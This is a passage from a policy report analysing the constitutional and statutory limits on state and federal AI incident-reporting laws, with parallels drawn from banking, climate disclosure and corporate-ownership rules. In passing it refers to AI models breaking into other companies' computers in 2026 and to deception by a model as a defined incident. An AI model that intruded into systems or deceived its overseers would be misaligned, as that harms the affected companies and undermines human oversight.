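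The office should also publish how many companies sent quarterly summaries. If it reports no incidents for 2026, that could mean that none met the definition or that companies failed to report them. Underreporting would be more likely if most large developers had also sent no summaries.

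## What has kept reporting duties from growing

California's legislature may expand the state's incident reporting in 2027, and New York's office can require new reports without a vote. Courts could strike down these duties, and politicians could repeal or narrow them. American courts have mostly upheld duties to give officials facts, but they have blocked several that made companies state opinions. The largest cuts to reporting in recent years came from politicians, often for reasons that had little to do with whether the reports were useful.

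No lawsuit against SB 53 or the RAISE Act was publicly known by early December 2026. The legal limits on both laws must therefore be inferred from cases on other subjects, including hotel registers, gambling and carbon emissions.

### Compelled speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to silence it, and this protection extends to companies. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests, one of which a court will apply to a disclosure law. Under strict scrutiny, the law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive. Under intermediate scrutiny, which applies to commercial speech, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and demand no more than necessary. The most lenient test allows a state to require factual and uncontroversial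 information if the requirement is reasonably related to its purpose and not too burdensome.

The lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised to represent women injured by a contraceptive device and promised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees. He didn't mention that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio discipline him for the omission because the state required him only to add a plain fact about his own terms, to keep the advertisement from misleading anyone.

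The Court was much less lenient in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had ordered licensed pregnancy centres, many of them run by opponents of abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. Unlicensed centres had to disclose that they had no medical licence. The Court held that both requirements were probably unconstitutional. The first notice advertised the state's services instead of describing the centre's own, and its subject was controversial. The second was too burdensome because California had not shown that the harm it addressed was more than hypothetical. This requirement to show harm could matter for AI, where the worst harms have not happened, though the break-ins of 2026 give a state more evidence than it had a year earlier.

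In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, issued two rulings on reports to officials. One, *X Corp. v. Bonta*, concerned a California law that required social media companies to report to the attorney general twice a year on how they moderated content. The attorney general would publish the reports. Each company had to explain whether and how it defined categories such as hate speech, racism and disinformation. The court applied strict scrutiny and blocked these requirements, though it suggested that a state could make a company disclose its existing moderation policies.

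The California law challenged in *NetChoice v. Bonta* applied to online services that children were likely to use. Before launching such a service, a company had to write a report on the risk that the service would expose children to harmful material, plan how to reduce that risk, and give the report to the attorney general on request. California argued that the First Amendment didn't apply because the reports were confidential. The court disagreed and blocked the requirement because the state was still making companies form and write down opinions about which content was harmful.

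#### The climate ruling of November 2026

The Ninth Circuit's 9 November 2026 decision in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez* is probably the best guide to how that court would treat the AI laws. The case concerned two California climate laws. SB 253 requires companies with revenue above $1 billion to publish their greenhouse gas emissions every year. SB 261 requires companies with revenue above $500 million to publish a report every two years on their financial risks from climate change.

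The court distinguished between these duties by what a company would have to disclose. It let California require companies to report their own emissions and those from the energy they buy. These are facts about a company's operations that matter to investors, so the court treated them as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the court also credited studies in which such mandatory reporting cut emissions by about 7 to 8 per cent.

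The court held that the other two duties probably violate the First Amendment. One was to report emissions by suppliers, customers and other third parties. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that companies would have had to collect this information from others or estimate it from industry averages, and the court thought neither method accurate enough. The other was to write SB 261's risk report, for which a company would have to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to its reputation, and judge how climate change should affect its plans. The court regarded these as value-laden judgements on a contested political subject.

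The ruling is preliminary, and one of the three judges partly dissented. In *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*, Stempel (2026) calls the ruling a partial victory for the business groups that sued. They could still win more, because a lower court must now decide whether the rest of SB 253 can stand without the part about third parties.

The court mentioned regulating emissions directly as one alternative to SB 261 that would restrict speech less. A limit on emissions doesn't force a company to say anything, but it interferes far more with how the company runs its business. By the same reasoning, a state that couldn't make AI developers publish their views on catastrophic risk might still be able to order them to run safety tests or keep a model off the market. Strict limits on compelled speech could therefore push legislators towards heavier kinds of regulation.

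#### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, has already brought a case of this kind. In December 2025 it sued over California's AB 2013 and asked the court to suspend the law, which requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, such as where the data came from and whether copyright protects any of it.

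In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to block California's training disclosure law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints much of his decision. He treated the required summaries as commercial speech because they help people compare models. For example, a customer might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data before asking it medical questions. He was inclined to think the summaries factual and uncontroversial, which would favor a more lenient test, but he applied intermediate scrutiny because the Supreme Court has seldom used the lenient test outside misleading advertising. He also warned that xAI might still win if evidence showed that the summaries were of little use to consumers.

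The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit. In July, Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reported that the company was asking for strict scrutiny, and that lawyers feared a broad ruling could undermine the public disclosure requirements in SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer for a group supporting California, thought the state would probably win. The climate ruling makes that more likely. A summary of a company's own training data is much closer to a report of its own emissions than to a forecast of climate risk, and later Ninth Circuit panels must generally follow the ruling unless a larger panel or the Supreme Court overturns it. The ruling doesn't bind the courts that would hear a challenge to New York's or Illinois's law.

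### Facts, opinions and confidential reports

These rulings suggest that a confidential, factual report to an agency is much safer legally than a published opinion about risk. A company's records can confirm how much compute it used, but to publish its view of whether a model could contribute to killing more than 50 people, the company has to make a prediction, apply the state's definition of a catastrophe and perhaps frighten its own customers. Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that judges are warier of disclosures that present a product as harmful than of those that only explain how it works.

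Confidentiality also protects trade secrets. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to list the ingredients of each brand and let the state publish the lists. Publication would have destroyed the value of secret recipes, and the state offered no compensation. SpaceXAI makes a similar argument against AB 2013. The argument would be harder to make against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because both let developers redact trade secrets.

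But a court can strike down a reporting duty even when the reports are confidential, as *NetChoice* shows. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made charities give California's attorney general the names of their major donors. About 60,000 charities renewed their registrations each year, but the state's investigators had hardly ever used the lists. The lists were supposed to stay confidential, but the attorney general's office had accidentally put nearly 2,000 of the forms online. The ruling was based on donors' freedom of association, which an AI company can't easily invoke. Still, officials who collect information and never use it will have trouble persuading any judge that they needed it. New York's demand for five years of ownership history is open to the same criticism.

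No court has ruled on any duty in the table, so the last column is an inference from the cases.

| Duty in the state AI laws | What the developer must state | Who sees it | Risk in a First Amendment case |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York disclosure statement | Names, addresses, owners | Officials, though the list of filers is public | Low |
| Incident report | What happened, and why it qualifies | Officials | Low |
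| Quarterly summary of internal-use risk | A judgement the developer has already made | Officials | Moderate |
| Safety framework | The developer's own policies | Public | Moderate |
| Summary of catastrophic risk at release | A prediction about harm | Public | Highest |

Even the last of these is easier to defend than SB 261's climate reports, because the developer summarises its own assessments of its own product, made under its own framework. Customers also have an obvious interest in whether that product is dangerous. An industry lawyer would answer that the state chose the subject and defined the risk. The outcome could depend on whether judges see the danger from AI as an engineering question or a political controversy.

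Reporting duties are hard to design because the reports that carry the least legal risk for a company are the ones outsiders can't check. The Midas Project's complaints against OpenAI, for example, relied on published documents. Legislators can partly solve this problem by requiring companies to publish facts, such as which tests they ran and how the model scored, instead of judgements.

### Searches, self-incrimination and fair notice

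The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 made banks keep records of customers' accounts and report large cash transactions to the Treasury. Banks argued that these compulsory reports were unreasonable searches, which the Fourth Amendment forbids. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld the reporting rules by six votes to three, holding that companies have no unqualified right to conduct their affairs in secret. However, two of the six justices, whose votes the majority needed, wrote separately that significantly extending the reports would raise difficult constitutional questions.

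On-the-spot demands for records are more vulnerable to legal challenge than regular reporting requirements. Los Angeles required hotels to keep a register of their guests and show it to any police officer who asked. An owner who refused could go to jail for up to six months. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the duty to show the register because owners had no chance to have a neutral official review the demand before they faced punishment. Hotels still had to keep the register. A law that let officials demand an AI laboratory's training logs on the spot would face the same objection, unless courts added AI to the short list of closely regulated industries, such as mining and gun dealing, where inspectors have more freedom.

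The Fifth Amendment protects people from being forced to incriminate themselves. A developer whose model has broken into another company's computers may worry that its incident report will become evidence against it. *Shapiro v. United States* (1948) suggests that the Fifth Amendment would offer it little protection. William Shapiro, a fruit wholesaler, had to keep sales records under wartime price controls. Officials demanded the records and prosecuted him for illegal sales, and the Supreme Court held that the Fifth Amendment didn't protect records the law required him to keep for a legitimate regulatory purpose.

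The main exception is *Marchetti v. United States* (1968). Federal law required professional gamblers to register and pay a tax, although gambling was a crime in almost every state, and tax officials made the register available to prosecutors. James Marchetti didn't register, and the Court overturned his conviction because the duty applied to a group already suspected of crime and registering would have amounted to a confession. Training a large model is legal, so AI developers are much more like Shapiro than Marchetti. More importantly, the Court has held for over a century that corporations have no privilege against self-incrimination. Employees do, but they generally can't use it to withhold the company's records.

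The Constitution also requires fair notice of a duty. Los Angeles once made anyone with a felony conviction register with the police after five days in the city. Virginia Lambert, who had been convicted of forgery, had lived there for more than seven years without registering. In *Lambert v. California* (1957), the Court overturned her conviction for failing to register because nothing showed that she knew of the duty or probably would have known. A developer spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run has a reason to ask about registration that a person merely being in a city does not. Justice Frankfurter predicted in dissent that the decision would become "a derelict on the waters of the law", and later courts have seldom extended it.

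A company may know it has a duty but not what the duty requires. xAI complained that AB 2013 didn't define "dataset" and that its list of topics was open-ended. Judge Bernal noted that xAI used the word "dataset" without difficulty in its own complaint, and thought a non-exhaustive list was probably clear enough. Developers would struggle to win a vagueness challenge to SB 53, except perhaps over the definition of deception by a model.

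### Whether the Defense Production Act could support standing reports

Federal officials also need a statute that authorises them to collect reports. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the President collect information needed to administer the act. Companies never challenged this use of the act in court, because the proposal never took effect.

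The department had a reasonable argument, because the act's language on information is broad and the department had long used it to make companies answer surveys about defence industries. The argument was weaker for moving from occasional surveys to quarterly reports with no end date. Under the text in the Federal Register, officials could also ask about the "safety and reliability" of models and about any activities that raised national security concerns. Some of those questions have little to do with whether industry can supply the armed forces.

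Two Supreme Court decisions would have helped anyone challenging the proposal in court. Under *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide a question of vast economic and political significance. Under *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. The proposal might well have survived anyway, because a form that takes about 15 companies a few hundred hours each is hardly a vast economic burden. Its questions about chips, capacity and security were the most likely to survive, and its questions about safety in general were the least likely.

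### Proportionality in Europe

European courts ask whether a measure is suitable for its aim, goes no further than necessary and does enough good to justify its harm to people's rights. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice applied this test to a directive that made telephone and internet companies keep records of everyone's communications for six months to two years. The records showed who had contacted whom, when and from where. The court accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim but struck down the whole directive because it covered people with no connection to any crime, didn't require a court or independent body to approve access to the data, and did too little to prevent abuse.

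The AI Act's two-week notice looks safe by comparison. It covers a few dozen models and reveals nothing about anyone's private life, and EU judges usually give legislators wide discretion over economic rules. Requiring cloud companies to store records of every customer's computing, in case one was training a large model, would be much closer to the directive.

A later case also bears on the choice between confidential and public reports. A 2018 EU directive gave everyone access to national registers of the people who own companies. In *Luxembourg Business Registers* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice struck down this general right of access as an unnecessary invasion of privacy, but authorities could still use the registers.

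### How bank reporting grew

Banking is the clearest example of a reporting duty that grew. In 1972 the US Treasury set the threshold for reporting cash transactions at $10,000 and never indexed it to inflation. Prices have risen roughly eightfold since, so an indexed threshold would now be near $80,000. A rule that once covered sums larger than most people ever handled in cash now covers the sale of a used car. Banks file about 20 million of these reports a year, and most of this expansion happened without anyone deciding on it.

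Congress also added duties to support the original one. Customers could avoid a report by splitting a large deposit into smaller ones, so Congress made that a crime in 1986. In the 1990s banks had to start reporting suspicious transactions of all kinds. After the September 2001 attacks they had to verify their customers' identities, and from 2018 they had to ask corporate customers who their owners were. These additions closely resemble the imagined series of AI duties that began with incident reports.

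Courts did little to stop bank reporting duties from growing. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000, and went from bank to bank buying cheques, each for just under the $10,000 reporting threshold. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because prosecutors hadn't proved he knew that splitting the payments was illegal. Within months, Congress amended the law so that prosecutors no longer had to prove this.

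As training runs grow, a fixed compute threshold covers more models every year without a vote in any legislature. The heavier state duties apply only to developers with $500 million in revenue, which slows this expansion, but that amount is also fixed and not adjusted for inflation.

### From reports to audits

AI rules have also grown by adding new kinds of duties. California required reports in 2025, and Illinois added yearly audits ten months later. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Illinois act as part of an emerging patchwork of state laws. The auditor must examine a developer's internal controls as well as its compliance, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and the public gets a summary and a redacted report.

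DLA Piper (2026) notes that Virginia has told state officials to study a system of independent verification, and that the draft Great American AI Act would have the federal government license and oversee auditing organisations. The Act would add another layer of oversight, in which developers report to the government, auditors check the developers, and officials check the auditors.

This growth doesn't show that the duties have outgrown their purpose. The most obvious gap in the other state laws is the lack of outside checks, and an audit that uncovers false reports would make every existing report more valuable. The banking example would become more relevant if states kept adding duties without checking whether the earlier ones had worked.

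### Retreats

Reporting duties can also shrink quickly. President Trump ended the federal reporting programme for AI on his first day in office in 2025, less than fifteen months after President Biden ordered it. He could do this by signing an order of his own because the programme rested on an executive order.

New York narrowed its act before it took effect, but this is weaker evidence of restraint than it first appears. The state gave up a rule about conduct and made it easier to expand the rules about information. The bill that the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amendments dropped the ban and cut the maximum fines to a tenth of those amounts. They also created an office, a register of large developers and a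 power to add reporting requirements. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that California's law has no equivalent to that broad rulemaking power.

#### The Corporate Transparency Act

The biggest retreat was over company ownership. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021 to expose shell companies used for money laundering. The act required most small companies to tell the Treasury who owned or controlled them. The Treasury estimated that about 32 million companies would have to report. Failing to report was punishable by fines of $500 a day and up to two years in prison.

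Business groups challenged the Corporate Transparency Act in court. A federal judge in Alabama ruled in March 2024 that Congress had exceeded its powers, and another in Texas suspended the law nationwide that December. The Supreme Court lifted the Texas order in January 2025. By March 2025 no nationwide order prevented the Treasury from enforcing the law, but it announced that it would not enforce it against American companies. It then exempted them by regulation, although Congress had not repealed any part of the act. About 12,000 foreign companies still had to report.

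This case shows that reporting duties can shrink, but it isn't a good model of restraint. The Treasury could have exempted the companies least likely to launder money. Instead it removed more than 99.9 per cent of reports, probably including many of the useful ones, since criminals can set up American shell companies as easily as foreign ones.

The state AI laws are less exposed to a revolt of this kind. The Corporate Transparency Act exempted many large companies and burdened millions of small ones, whose owners had never heard of it and might face prison. The AI laws put their heaviest duties on perhaps a dozen rich companies, though these can organise and lobby much more easily than 32 million small ones.

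#### Federal efforts to override state law

Federal politicians have also tried to stop states from regulating AI. A budget bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the ban. In December President Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". In the order he also told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that might compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws.

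An executive order can't repeal a state law. Agencies have to win in court or point to a federal statute that already overrides it. Six months after the president's order, states were increasingly regulating AI despite his warning not to, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). New York amended its act and Illinois passed its own during 2026.

Congress could override state laws, but this might increase the reporting burden, since developers could face much larger fines even if they had fewer forms to file. Roll Call reports that a document from one sponsor's office described the laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized" under the draft Great American AI Act, with state attorneys general enforcing the federal standards. AB 2013 would instead lose its force. Developers could owe up to $1 million a day for violating the draft's safety requirements,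 while California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

### Limits written into the rules

Legislators can build limits into a duty when they create it. Some of these limits have worked in other fields.

#### Adjustable thresholds

An indexed threshold has the best record of keeping a reporting duty from growing. Companies planning a large merger must notify the US government before they complete it, so officials can examine the deal in time to stop it. The basic threshold was $15 million for more than 20 years. Congress raised it to $50 million from 2001 and tied it to the size of the economy from 2005, and by 2025 it was $126.4 million. Filings fell from nearly 5,000 in the 2000 fiscal year to about 1,200 in 2002. The end of a merger boom caused part of that fall, but the change shows that a government can raise a threshold and still require advance notice.

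An AI threshold is harder to index because, as the evidence on compute shows, officials would have to choose between following the largest runs and following a fixed level of danger. The European Commission can adjust its threshold without new legislation. In California, an earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust which developers it covered, but amendments replaced this power with annual recommendations to the legislature, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The change prevents officials from expanding or narrowing the law on their own.

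#### Expiry dates

An expiry date forces legislators to decide whether they still want a reporting duty. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act has an expiry date, and experience elsewhere suggests that adding one might not do much to limit the duty. Many of the powers in the Defense Production Act expire unless Congress renews them, and Congress has renewed them dozens of times since 1950.

Sometimes an expiry date does take effect, but for reasons unrelated to whether the law works. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that voluntarily share information about cyber threats, lapsed for several weeks in the autumn of 2025. Roll Call attributes the delay in agreeing a long-term renewal partly to political objections to a federal cybersecurity agency. Companies lost the law's protection without anybody concluding that sharing information had failed. An expiry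 date works better if someone independent has to assess the duty beforehand, as the nine-year blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes.

#### Accepting another government's report

Letting a company file once for several governments cuts the burden without losing information. Since 2008, mortgage lenders in the United States have used a shared online system to apply for licences from different states, so the idea is practical. The three state laws already allow this for AI incidents, but no suitable federal standard exists yet.

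Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. New York's act already permits its office to share them. Officials in a state without its own law could then learn of a danger. But sharing reduces paperwork only if the other state accepts the shared report instead of requiring a separate one. It also gives more people access to sensitive files, and the New York State Legislature's exemption is from New York's public records law, which doesn't bind agencies in other states.

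The same act's duties apply in addition to those under other laws, so New York has no general rule against duplication. California has a partial rule, because SB 53 prevents cities and counties from adding their own rules for frontier models.

#### Redaction and exemptions

Redaction limits what a reporting duty exposes. The Securities and Exchange Commission has long let companies black out sensitive terms in the contracts they file, and investors still read the filings. But companies may black out too much. AI developers must generally justify their redactions, but nobody routinely checks whether those justifications are true.

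New York's exemption for academic research has little practical effect, because a training run above 10^26 operations costs far more than universities can usually afford. The exemption would matter if legislators lowered the threshold. By contrast, the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal expressly included academic institutions among the organisations it could cover.

#### The Paperwork Reduction Act

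The Paperwork Reduction Act is a general US law against excessive federal forms. A federal agency that wants to put the same questions to ten or more people must estimate the burden, invite public comment and get approval from the White House budget office. Each approval lasts at most three years. If the form doesn't display a valid approval number, the government can't punish anyone for ignoring it. This protection has worked in individual cases. In 1989 the Ninth Circuit overturned the convictions of miners who had not filed operating plans with the Forest Service, because the filing requirement had no valid approval number.

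The Paperwork Reduction Act has failed to reduce the total time Americans spend on federal paperwork. Congress revised the act in 1995 and set a goal of cutting the burden by 10 per cent in each of the next two years and by 5 per cent in each of the four after that. Instead, the total rose from about 7 billion hours a year in the late 1990s to more than 10 billion by the early 2020s. Officials review each form separately, and almost any form looks reasonable by itself.

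A federal survey of nine AI developers can still fall under the Paperwork Reduction Act's ten-person rule, because officials presume that a survey of most of an industry reaches ten people. A general regulation is automatically treated as reaching ten, so the 2024 proposal would have needed approval every three years. The act doesn't apply to states, so New York's and California's offices can keep asking a question without anyone's approval.

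### Signs that AI duties have outgrown their purpose

How often officials use the additional reports is a better measure of whether a duty has grown too far than the total number of reports, which may rise under a useful duty as more companies train large models. Suppose an office receives 40 risk summaries a year and acts on 10. After the legislature expands the duty, it receives 400 and acts on 12, so 360 extra reports have led to only two extra actions. The expansion may still have been worthwhile if those two actions prevented serious harm, but not if officials merely asked for missing signatures.

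The banking and charity cases suggest some other warning signs:

- Officials add a question without explaining who will use the answer.
- Most fines are for late or incomplete forms, while companies that conceal incidents go unpunished.
- Agencies use the information for unrelated purposes.
- Legislators create offences that only protect other reporting duties, as Congress did with split deposits.
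- The number of companies covered grows for years without anyone reviewing the threshold.

None of these had clearly happened with the AI laws by December 2026. New York had barely opened its register, and no AI developer is known to have paid a fine for a missing form. The first thing to watch is probably how New York's office uses its power to add requirements. It could fill a gap in the present law by asking developers for notice of large training runs and explaining how its staff will respond, or it could repeat the history of bank reporting by adding questions every year and never removing any.
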